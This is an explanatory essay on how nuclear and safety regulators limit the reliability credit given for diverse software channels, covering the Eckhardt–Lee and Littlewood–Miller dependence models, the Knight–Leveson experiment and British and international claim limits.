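# How safety regulators limit credit for software diversity, and what an honest independence claim for AI agents would need

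## Diverse software and the credit claimed for it

Software diversity is the use of differently developed programs for the same safety purpose. For example, a nuclear plant's owner might install two programs, written by different teams, that can each shut down the reactor, hoping that a mistake in one will be missing from the other. Airbus used this approach in its A320, A330 and A340 airliners, and several railways have used it in their signalling, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). Regulators accept the practice but are much warier of giving credit for it, which means allowing a company to claim higher reliability or relaxing other requirements. They are specifically wary of the claim that the probability of two programs failing together equals the product of their individual, small probabilities of failure.

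### A shutdown system with two channels

The computer in a reactor shutdown system reads temperatures, pressures and flow rates at regular intervals. When the readings show the reactor leaving its safe range, the computer must release the control rods to stop the chain reaction. An occasion on which the system has to act is called a demand, and demands on a real plant are likely to come months apart. Littlewood and colleagues treat a demand as the whole sequence of readings during such an event, so a slow loss of coolant and a sudden one are different demands even if both end at the same temperature.

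The usual measure of such a system is its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails to act correctly on a randomly chosen demand. A pfd of 10⁻³ means one failure in a thousand demands, on average.

Programs do not wear out. They fail because of systematic faults, which are mistakes in specification, design or code that cause failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. A program that gets a demand wrong once will get the same demand wrong every time until someone corrects the fault. We can still speak of its chance of failure because nobody knows which demand the reactor will produce next, or whether the program will mishandle it. Littlewood and colleagues treat all possible demands as a space, attach a probability to each, and mark the ones on which the program fails. The pfd is the sum of the probabilities of the marked demands. No one could list them all for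 a real reactor, but the model is useful because most of the trouble with diversity arguments concerns how two such sets overlap.

The system can also have a second computer, wired so that either one can release the rods. Each computer with its sensors is a channel, a part of the system that can perform the safety function alone. This is a one-out-of-two system, which succeeds if either channel works.

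If the second channel is an exact copy of the first, it protects well against random hardware failure. When a memory chip burns out in channel A, the same model of chip in channel B is very probably still working. The copy protects far less against systematic faults, because both channels run the same program on nearly the same readings, and a demand that causes one to fail will usually cause the other to fail too. Engineers call the failure of two or more channels from one shared cause a common cause failure. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), advises that simple redundancy improves hardware reliability but brings software only a limited gain, and one that is hard to prove.

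Running identical copies of a program gives some protection against software faults, because the copies share every fault but do not always meet the conditions that trigger it at the same moment. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, in which two copies of the same software, running only loosely in step, survived 82% of the failures caused by software. Many of those failures needed a particular state of the operating system that did not arise on both machines. A reactor's designers can rely on this only to a limited extent, because if the program responds wrongly to a certain kind of coolant loss, both copies will respond wrongly to the same event.

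Several well-known accidents and incidents had this form. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) begins with the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software. A number overflowed in the active unit, which shut itself down as designed. The backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. At NATS, Britain's air traffic control company, a flight server hit a latent fault and stopped. The standby server ran the same software and also stopped, and the outage affected up to 1,900 flights. In June 2020 an Airbus A330 landing at Taipei lost all three of its primary flight control computers almost at once, which disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software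 had run on more than 8.7 million flights without showing the problem.

### Different programs for the same job

If copies share every fault, the natural remedy is to write the second program from scratch. The idea predates electronics. Charles Babbage, writing when computers were people who did calculations, was probably the first to recommend using two of them.

Software engineers took up diversity in the 1970s. Brian Randell's recovery blocks, proposed in 1975, ran one version of a routine, tested its output, and went back to try an alternate version if the test failed. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming, in which two or more teams write functionally equivalent programs from one specification, the programs run in parallel, and a vote chooses among their results. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) treats these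 as the field's two founding proposals. The two-channel shutdown system is a simpler relative of N-version programming that needs no vote, because either channel can stop the reactor. It was uncertain from the start how much the separate effort would help, and Avizienis himself wrote of the method's "fundamental conjecture".

Some projects let the teams choose their own methods and rely on the natural differences between people. Others prescribe different programming languages, algorithms or tools. Nuclear regulators prefer to start earlier, with what each channel measures. In the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries ask for functional diversity whenever possible, meaning the use of different measurements or principles to reach the same safety goal.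 For example, channel A might trip the reactor on high temperature and channel B on high pressure. Ideally, one channel does a very simple task, such as comparing a temperature with a fixed limit, while the other does the more complex calculation. A mistake in the calculation then cannot affect both channels, although a mistake in the operating system still can if they run on the same one.

The same regulators require evidence that each channel's program is good on its own, and they do not accept diversity as a substitute for that evidence. They also write that their positions still apply to artificial intelligence, including machine learning, as plants begin to consider it.

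### Multiplying the two figures

Someone now has to persuade the regulator that the shutdown system is good enough. The means is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose the evidence supports a pfd of 10⁻³ for channel A and the same for channel B. Different teams wrote the two programs, and the system fails only if both channels fail. The tempting calculation is

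10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

or one failure in a million demands.

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities is tempting largely because it requires far less testing than the alternatives. According to Littlewood and colleagues, showing with 99% confidence that a probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no worse than 10⁻³ takes about 4,600 representative demands without a failure. The number rises in proportion as the claim tightens, so demonstrating 10⁻⁶ directly for the whole system would take about 4.6 million. Multiplying the pfds of two channels gives the same figure after about 4,600 tests of each.

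*Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) describes discussions with people involved in licensing a real two-channel protection system that needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁶. The engineers reached that figure by multiplying the pfds claimed for the two channels, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². They knew that the channels might not be independent, but argued that both claims were so pessimistic that they could absorb a modest amount of dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo were sceptical because the argument uses pessimism about each channel's pfd to offset optimism about independence, without establishing that the pessimism is large enough.

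The optimism enters at a precise point. The correct formula for the pair is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

and the tempting calculation puts plain 10⁻³ in the last place. It assumes that the news of A's failure on this demand leaves B's chances exactly where they were. That is what statistical independence means.

Imagine a million equally likely demands. At a pfd of 10⁻³, channel A mishandles 1,000 of them and so does channel B. The joint failure rate, the rate at which the channels fail on the same demand, depends entirely on how many demands the two lists have in common:

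| Demands on both lists | Pfd of the one-out-of-two system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 (independence) | 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ |

If 100 demands defeat both channels, each channel still handles 90% of the demands that defeat the other, but the system is a hundred times worse than multiplying their failure probabilities would predict. If 1,000 demands defeat both, the second channel adds nothing. Independence is one point in this range, and there is no special reason to assume it is the true one. Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest that an assessor might reasonably be 90% sure that two channels do no worse than independence, but could not reasonably be 90% sure that they are exactly independent.

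If engineers could freely multiply failure probabilities, they could also claim high reliability for a combination of unreliable systems. Four systems that each fail one time in ten would have a combined failure probability of 10⁻⁴. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software expressly rules out this approach.

### Separate development, different faults, independent failure

Littlewood and colleagues distinguish diversity in the development process, in the resulting programs, and in how those programs fail. Each supports a different claim. People who defend multiplying the programs' failure probabilities often call the programs "independent" because the programmers never spoke to each other and used different languages. Littlewood and colleagues complain that writers on diversity use this word too freely, when its only formal definition here is the statistical one.

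Separate development is a claim about people and procedures, and project records can largely show whether it is true. But the separation may be incomplete. If one team finds an error in the common specification, the managers may send a correction to every team, and the teams have then communicated indirectly.

Separate development makes it more plausible that the two versions of a program contain different faults, but does not establish it. Both teams work from the same requirements, so if the requirements set the trip temperature too high, both versions will trip too late. A shared compiler or library can introduce the same fault into both channels. Reviewers can compare the faults that testing has found in each version, but not the faults that remain undiscovered.

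Two programs can have entirely different faults and still not fail independently, because statistical independence depends on which demands make each program fail. Suppose that channel A's program loses precision when coolant flow is very low, and that channel B's program takes too long to finish its calculation under the same condition. A reviewer would record these as two unrelated mistakes, made by different people in different parts of the code, but a single low-flow demand defeats both channels. The project records would not reveal this, and comparing the faults might not either, unless the reviewer asked which demands trigger each one.

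An assessor can multiply the failure probabilities of two systems only if the systems fail independently. Good evidence that separate teams built them and that their faults differ should still raise the assessor's confidence in the pair, but it does not yield a number. In several experiments, separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict. Despite much research, ONR regards it as an open question whether anyone can demonstrate enough independence between two complex computer systems to justify the multiplication. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software considers total independence usually impossible to demonstrate. Its members find it more realistic to accept a case that admits some dependence between the channels, often of unknown size, and shows that the system still performs its safety function.

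### Three ways to limit the credit

Regulators have found different ways to recognise diversity without accepting the figure obtained by multiplying the systems' failure probabilities. British nuclear practice uses a claim limit, which is the lowest failure probability a regulator will normally accept for a system or combination of systems, even if the calculated figure is lower. ONR sets the limit at 10⁻⁴ for a single computer-based safety system, and normally expects a simple hardware system alongside it when a plant needs a lower failure probability.

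In its *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead assumes that the common failure happens, and the designer has to show what would protect the plant when it does.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, limits the credit for diverse software to one level of rigour. It rates each element's systematic capability, the confidence that the element is free of dangerous systematic faults, from 1 to 4. According to *Systematic Safety Integrity*, a guide to the rule by the consultancy Kenexis, two sufficiently independent elements at the same level may count together as one level higher. Two shutdown channels at level 2 could therefore reach level 3 as a pair, but not level 4, however different their programs are.

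## Why failure probabilities of separate versions cannot be multiplied

On average, multiplying the failure probabilities of two program versions underestimates how often they fail together, even if the teams that wrote them worked in perfect isolation. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum. The result holds as long as some demands are harder to program correctly than others.

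### Some demands are harder than others

Nobody knows in advance which program a team will write, so Eckhardt and Lee treat development as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write to the specification. For any demand x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on x. If θ(x) is 0.1, a team has a one in ten chance of writing a program that fails on x. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of the demand.

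Averaging θ over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the expected pfd of a single version:

E[pfd] = E[θ]

Suppose two teams each write a version, and each version has a chance θ(x) of failing on a particular demand x. Because neither team influenced the other, multiplying is correct for this one known demand, and the chance that both versions fail on it is θ(x)².

Nobody knows which demand the reactor will produce next, however, so the joint figure has to be an average over demands:

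P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The tempting calculation averages first and squares afterwards, which gives (E[θ])². The difference between the two is the variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty varies from demand to demand:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only when θ has the same value on every demand that can actually occur. So multiplying the failure probabilities gives the right answer if all demands are equally difficult, and an answer that is too optimistic otherwise. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications. They also warned that versions that rarely fail can still be far from independent if the difficulty is concentrated in a few demands.

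Two programs with no connection can still fail dependently because they face the same demand. When A fails on an unknown demand, that is evidence that the demand is difficult, so B is more likely to fail on it too. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins, neither of which affects the other, under one of two conditions chosen at random. Under one condition each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, and under the other a 0.6 chance. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that multiplying gives.

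### How large the error can be

The error from multiplying is small with coins but can be enormous with reliable software, because most demands are easy and the failures cluster in the hard ones.

Suppose that 1% of demands have θ = 0.1 and all the others have θ = 0. The expected pfd of each version is

0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³

and the product for two versions is 10⁻⁶. The true expected figure is

0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴

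which is a hundred times worse. In a million demands, 10,000 are difficult, and A fails on about 1,000 of them. B has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each of those 1,000, so about 100 defeat both. Across all demands B fails only once in a thousand times, but where A has failed, B fails once in ten.

The result depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. In every row below, each version has an expected pfd of 10⁻³, and demands outside the difficult group have θ = 0.

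| Share of demands that are difficult | θ on those demands | Expected joint pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10⁻³ |

Testing each version alone would give much the same pfd in all four cases. A company could therefore estimate each channel's pfd correctly and still be wrong about the pair's by a factor of a thousand.

Eckhardt and Lee made a similar calculation for systems that take a majority vote. They assumed a population of programs with an average failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Reducing the system's failure probability below 10⁻⁹ takes five versions according to the independence formula, but seventeen according to theirs. If an input causes more than half the programs in a population to fail, adding versions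 to the vote makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

The theorem concerns the average over all the pairs that teams might have written. A particular pair may have no failures in common, and Eckhardt and Lee point out that such a pair would not refute the theorem, just as two heads in two tosses do not show that a coin is biased. But a project cannot use the theorem to find out whether its own pair shares failures. As Littlewood and colleagues note, estimating θ for even one demand would take many separately developed programs for the same job, and a real project has two or three.

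### Using two development methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw from the same population of programs, so that a demand which is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If a manager makes the teams use different languages, algorithms or test methods, each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the joint figure becomes

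P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative when the demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, if the 1% of demands that are difficult for method A were entirely different from the 1% that are difficult for method B, the versions would never fail together and the joint pfd would be zero. If half of the difficult demands are common to both methods, the joint pfd is 0.005 × 0.1², or 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is still fifty times the product of the separate pfds. The joint pfd is no higher than that product only if the methods share at most one in a hundred of their difficult demands.

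Using two methods is still sensible when nobody knows which is better. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, the expected joint pfd of a mixed pair cannot exceed the average of the figures for a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions. Littlewood and colleagues regard the Eckhardt–Lee result as the pessimistic extreme of this wider model, and think it reasonable to believe that real projects do somewhat better.

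A negative covariance would be very valuable to a licensing engineer, because the product of the two versions' failure probabilities would then be a safe upper bound on the probability that both fail. No one has found a way to show that a real pair of versions has a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental programs and found it positive in one and negative in the other. The negative result came from a somewhat contrived experiment with deliberately seeded errors, and it required 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other. Littlewood and colleagues say that such data will never exist for a real system.

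People who know a development method well can often say what kinds of mistake it encourages, but they rarely know how often those mistakes would cause failures in operation. If method B's programs are much less reliable than method A's, they may also fail on enough of the demands that are difficult for A's programs to make an A–B pair worse than two A versions, even though the methods differ greatly. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, concluded that existing knowledge supported no strong general recommendation on which practices to use. More than a decade later, Littlewood and Povyakalo still called it a moot point whether anyone could in practice make two methods different enough to get negative association.

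The same reasoning applies to functional diversity. If one channel measures temperature and the other measures pressure, there is good reason to expect that the sensors will not fail together, but the programmers may still have found the same events difficult. Littlewood and colleagues treat functional diversity as a special kind of forced diversity that needs its own evidence before anyone claims a low correlation between failures caused by design mistakes.

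### The Knight–Leveson experiment

These models explain how separately written programs could fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson ran an experiment and used a formal statistical test to find out whether this happens in practice.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar echoes, check them against fifteen geometrical conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each student had tested and debugged a program, it had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. Each program got a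 different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million. A program failed a test case if any of the 241 values it had to compute was wrong. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time.

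Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. The paper does not give the number expected under independence, but the individual failure rates imply about 126. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level. On two cases, eight of the 27 versions failed at once.

Their counts also show how a one-out-of-two system would have performed. The average version failed on about 700 of the million cases, and the average pair failed together on about 13. Squaring the average failure rate predicts about 0.5 joint failures. Adding a second version therefore cut failures by a factor of roughly 50, but joint failures were about 26 times as frequent as multiplication predicted. People who cite the experiment as a case against diversity tend to leave out the reduction in failures.

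Knight and Leveson later found 45 faults in the code, about half of which involved two or more programs. In some cases, different programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle at the middle point could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This omission caused one version to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases.

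The cosine mistake shows why dependence between versions should not be judged by comparing their code. It caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions that shared it, but it made more than one of them fail together on only eight cases. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also found correlated failures caused by apparently different logical errors, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. Certain special cases in the input were hard to handle at several points in the solution, and different programmers made mistakes at different points. Such cases are very close to what Eckhardt and Lee mean by a difficult demand.

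Language models have since made programs much cheaper to write, and people have begun to experiment with creating many versions from one specification (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026).

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to found N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment for several years. They argued that it had tested a casual classroom process rather than N-version programming as practised at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and that UCLA's own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

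The claim of a different result rested mainly on a UCLA study of six programs for controlling an aircraft. The researchers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this count doesn't settle the question, because independence concerns failures, which the study had not tested for independence. Probably the most damaging point in their reply is that the analysis of a larger experiment led by NASA, with Kelly among the researchers, also rejected independence. That experiment used 20 versions developed by a method close to UCLA's.

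The critics also called the testing inadequate. Joseph wrote that two hundred acceptance tests would be unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures fell short of that standard, but said that the acceptance tests only screened out unsuitable programs after the students had done their own testing. Their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, much lower than in the UCLA experiments that reported a failure rate. More testing might not have changed the outcome. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight versions of a program found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

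Both programs were tiny by industrial standards, but Avizienis and Lyu thought Knight and Leveson's problem was too small to allow much diversity, because its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that their specification was short because they had removed everything about how to solve the problem, whereas UCLA's prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ.

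Joseph also objected to the definition of failure, arguing that if two versions in a three-version vote are wrong in different ways, the voter can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has failed if it produces no result when one is needed. This argument hardly matters for a two-channel shutdown system, which needs only one channel to release the rods.

The objection that the programmers were students is harder to dismiss, and it also applies to the UCLA experiments. Professionals might share fewer mistakes, or they might share more because their training is similar. In one anecdotal case from the experiment, a programmer with more than ten years' experience produced faults that correlated with those of a student who had none.

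Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they had tested, and their factor of 26 should not be applied to a reactor. But an engineer who multiplies failure probabilities needs evidence that the versions fail independently in the system in question, and showing that one experiment was small or used inexperienced programmers does not provide it. A better experiment could not easily provide it either. Knight and Leveson could test independence because their programs failed often enough for them to count the failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

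### Shared specifications and other common influences

Knight and Leveson attributed the common faults to mistakes in geometry and numerical analysis rather than blaming their specification, whose ambiguities an earlier experiment had already exposed. Most projects cannot count on starting with a specification this clear.

The most difficult demands are those affected by a mistake in the shared specification. Every team that follows the specification correctly will write a program that fails on them, so θ is close to 1 for these demands. If they make up one in 10,000 demands, the joint pfd cannot fall below 10⁻⁴, however many versions the company buys and however good the programmers are.

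Writing several specifications helps only if the people who write them think differently. Kelly and Avizienis used specifications in three languages for one experiment, but the same person wrote all three, and Knight and Leveson considered them independent in syntax only. C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two specifications written separately in a formal language and checked them against each other mathematically to repair discrepancies before programming began.

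Repairing a shared specification creates a difficulty of its own, because a correction sent to every team ends their isolation. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the earlier models to cover influences of this kind, which include corrections to the specification and test cases used on both versions. If the influence can turn out in different ways, the chance that both versions fail on a given demand x becomes

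θ_AB(x) = θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) + Cov

where the covariance measures how far the influence pushes the two teams in the same direction. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, multiplying was at least correct for one known demand. With common influences it can be wrong even there.

Isolating the teams is not necessarily the best policy, because a clarification sent to all of them can make the system more reliable even as it makes their versions' failures more dependent. Suppose that an ambiguous sentence gives each isolated team an independent 30% chance of mishandling a certain demand. The chance that both mishandle it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Now suppose that the manager issues a clarification that has a 95% chance of removing the problem and a 5% chance of misleading both teams. The versions' failures on this demand are now completely dependent, since if one fails the other does too, but the chance that both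 fail has dropped from 9% to 5%.

Salako and Strigini argue that projects should weigh such trade-offs case by case. They reject the common view that a project must choose between completely isolating its teams and having no diversity at all. Boeing took something like that view when it decided against diverse application software for the 777 because it thought isolation would hamper communication between its engineers. Some deliberate contact may even produce negative dependence, for example if a manager lets both teams choose their algorithms but forbids them to choose the same one. Running the same tests on both versions may make their remaining failures more dependent, but can still be worthwhile if it improves each version enough.

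A safety case that relies on the teams' isolation is weak because isolation does not make their versions fail independently, and a project with less isolation might have produced a safer system.

### Whether diversity pays without independence

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, accepted that versions fail dependently but argued that diversity is still worth buying. He compared three versions of ordinary quality with a majority vote (a two-out-of-three system) to a single version that receives all the effort. He judged that the state of the art in software development could not improve one program as much as voting improves three ordinary ones, and he expected the advantage of voting to grow as the required reliability rose.

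The Knight–Leveson data offer some support for this argument. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated that the average two-out-of-three system built from the 27 programs was 19 times more reliable than the average single program. A company that spent the price of three versions on one would have to make it fail less than a nineteenth as often as the average single program to do better.

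However, much of the factor of 19 comes from one bad program, which accounts for just over half of all the failures in the experiment. Without it, the advantage of voting drops to a factor of 11. This suggests that diversity partly protects against an unusually poor program. That protection is useful to a buyer who cannot tell in advance which program will be the poor one, but less so to a buyer whose process reliably removes such programs.

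Littlewood and colleagues then tested whether the advantage grows with quality by removing the worst programs one by one, to imitate a better development process. The advantage fell to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 after fifteen, when only a handful of coincident failures remained. This broadly fits Hatton's prediction, but the NASA experiment showed the opposite trend. Its 20 versions ran under six sets of conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Where the average version failed on 0.6% of inputs, voting improved reliability by a factor of 64. Where the versions were most reliable, failing on about 0.004% of inputs, it improved reliability by a factor of only 2. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but the opposite trends are enough to show that Hatton's assumption is not a general law.

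According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha found in 2001 that when a project has limited time, building one reliable implementation almost always beats building three and voting on their outputs. That result depends on how quickly extra effort improves a single program, which varies from project to project.

Hatton was right that diversity can be worthwhile even when versions do not fail independently. Every controlled experiment that Littlewood and colleagues knew of in 2001 found that multiple-version systems were more reliable on average than single versions. That may be reason enough for a company to buy a second version, but a regulator has to judge the particular system the company built, and an average gain does not show how reliable that system is. In the Knight–Leveson data, some of the two-out-of-three systems were considerably less reliable than some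 of the single programs.

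## Numerical ceilings in British and international nuclear practice

Nuclear regulators have to judge the reliability of a particular pair of programs, but neither the theory nor the experiments give a figure for a single pair. Regulators in Britain and several other countries therefore set a claim limit, or ceiling, on how much reliability an operator can claim. With a ceiling of 10⁻⁴, an operator who calculates 10⁻⁶ can normally claim only 10⁻⁴ and has to find the remaining factor of 100 elsewhere in the plant. An operator who calculates a weaker figure, such as 10⁻³, claims that figure.

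The ceiling limits the reliability an operator can claim for a system, even if the system is more reliable than that. Two programs might fail together only once in ten million demands, but the operator has no way to show this, and the regulator gives credit only for what the operator can show.

Operators want very low figures because of the way they analyse accidents. In ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, the regulator gives 10⁻⁷ a year as a typical cut-off for high-hazard plants. If a credible sequence of failures is more frequent than that, the designers have to show that the plant has suitable protection against it. Suppose that a reactor loses coolant flow once in ten years. If the shutdown system has a pfd of 10⁻⁶, the frequency of a flow loss followed by a failed shutdown is

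10⁻¹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁷ a year

and the designers can stop there. If the regulator credits the system with only 10⁻⁴, the frequency is 10⁻⁵ a year, and they need something else that would protect the plant when the shutdown system fails.

### The Task Force's common position

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software first published its common position in 2000 and has revised it several times since. Members routinely use the document when they review safety systems, although it is neither a standard nor a set of regulations. The members unanimously agree on positions worded with "shall", and operators need to satisfy them. An alternative may sometimes be good enough, but the members expect it to be hard to justify. Most members support the practices worded with "should", though some may not apply them systematically. Each chapter also includes a non-binding discussion of the issues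 that explains the members' thinking.

| Subject | Status | The Task Force's view |
|---|---|---|
| A claim below 10⁻⁴ for a single software-based system | Binding | Treat with extreme caution |
| Several low-reliability systems in place of one high-reliability system | Binding | Not allowed |
| Diversity in place of evidence that each channel is sound | Binding | Not allowed |
| Functional diversity | Binding | Use whenever possible |
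| A reliability target for a combination of computer-based systems | Recommended | Make it demonstrably conservative |
| A simple non-computer system as the second of two | Recommended | Consider it |
| A claim of very high reliability when the channels share part of the development lifecycle | Recommended | Lower the claim |
| Total independence between channels | Discussion | Usually impossible to demonstrate |

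The 10⁻⁴ figure applies to failures on demand and to dangerous failures per year. It comes from nuclear industry standards, which already called for caution below that level. According to the Task Force, nobody can measure the reliability of a computer-based system precisely, and most estimates rest on expert judgement. Testing can help, but supporting even 10⁻⁴ takes around 50,000 representative tests without a failure. Under "extreme caution", an operator may still argue for 10⁻⁵, but has to overcome the regulator's presumption that the evidence cannot support it.

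These numerical positions matter only where someone has set a numerical target. Birla and Sydnor (2015), in *(Availability of) An International Report on Safety Critical Software for Nuclear Reactors*, explain that the US NRC left the reliability chapter out of its review of the 2014 edition. The review covered only deterministic assessment, in which engineers assume a failure and examine its consequences without estimating how likely the failure is.

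The ban on combining weak systems prevents an obvious way of getting round the ceiling. In the earlier example of four systems with a pfd of 10⁻¹ each, about 44 successful tests would support each figure with 99% confidence, so the operator could claim 10⁻⁴ after fewer than 200 tests. But each system would fail on a tenth of all demands, and if only a tenth of those failures were common to all four, the combined pfd would be 10⁻², a hundred times worse than claimed. The Task Force therefore requires software of the highest possible quality in each diverse system.

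The Task Force sets no numerical ceiling for a pair of good systems. It recommends a conservative target that accounts for everything that could make the channels fail together. It also recommends reviewing this position as research progresses, in particular so that regulators can set claim limits for diverse systems.

### What the operator has to justify

An operator gets no credit for diversity until each channel is acceptable on its own. The Task Force regards correct and complete design as the primary defence against common cause failure, and diversity as a secondary one. It would reject a channel if the operator could not show that the channel met its specification, if the specification might be incomplete or ambiguous, or if the channel could not always take over properly when the other failed. The last condition is easy to overlook, because two programs may each pass every test and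 still interfere with each other when one stops.

The operator then has to justify the differences between the channels. The binding positions list fifteen items of good practice for this purpose. Some concern people, such as using separate teams to derive the requirements, write the programs and check them, with no direct communication between the development teams. Others concern the finished system, including different functions, hardware, operating systems, programming languages, timing and order of execution. The list also covers development methods, tools, compilers and ways of testing. It includes avoiding unnecessary complexity, which gives programmers fewer chances to make a mistake but is not a difference between channels.

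An operator does not have to adopt all fifteen items, but must justify the design against them. The operator must also specifically justify anything the channels still have in common, and explain how it affects reliability and the potential for common cause failure.

Shutdown channels can also share software through equipment that people don't usually think of as a computer. Many modern sensors contain a microprocessor that runs its own software, so two channels that use the same model of sensor have software in common even if their main programs have nothing in common. The Task Force warns that sharing a single resource, such as a means of communication, can compromise independence. Its binding position therefore calls for the "necessary" independence between channels, which is weaker than total independence.

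The recommended practice is stricter when the operator claims very high reliability from diversity. The operator must show that the channels used dissimilar means in all aspects of the development lifecycle, and any exception should reduce the claim. The Task Force gives no scale for the reduction, so two regulators could reduce the claim by different amounts for the same shared compiler.

A scale would be hard to defend because, as Knight and Leveson's programs showed, counting what two projects share is a poor guide to how often their programs will fail on the same demand. Not every difference on the list is clearly beneficial either, since some communication between teams can make the pair of programs more reliable. The Task Force acknowledges that its guidance on choosing differences rests mainly on engineering judgement and that scientific support for those choices is still an open research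 question.

The preference for functional diversity has a firmer basis, because functional diversity gives each team a different problem to solve. The Task Force requires designers to preserve this difference in the structure of the application software, so that later design decisions do not remove it.

A simple non-computer system takes the same idea further. It might use relays or fixed electronic logic to compare a reading with a limit and release the control rods. No software fault can stop it, and engineers can examine it much more completely than a large program. The usual arguments for diverse hardware rely on this simplicity, and the Task Force points out that they may not apply to two diverse computer systems, which both tend to be complex. If a plant needs two diverse safety systems and one uses a computer, the Task Force recommends only that the designers consider a simple non-computer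 design for the other.

### The British limit on common cause failure

Britain has a numerical limit for the joint failure of redundant or diverse equipment. In its Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge safety cases, ONR (2014, last revised January 2020) writes that claims for common cause failure "should not be better than one failure per 100 000 demands", or 10⁻⁵. The limit applies to pumps and valves as well as programs, whereas the 10⁻⁴ limit in ONR's guide for inspectors applies to a single computer-based safety system.

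The limit of 10⁻⁵ applies to a simple system. ONR warns that a complex or novel system may need a worse figure, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³, depending also on the nature of the threat and the capability of the equipment. A system made of two large programs is hardly simple, so its owner should expect one of the worse figures.

ONR describes 10⁻⁵ as its judgement of the best limit that current data and methods of analysis could reasonably support. No formula produces the figure. ONR would consider a lower figure in exceptional circumstances if better data and analysis allowed an operator to make a strong case for it.

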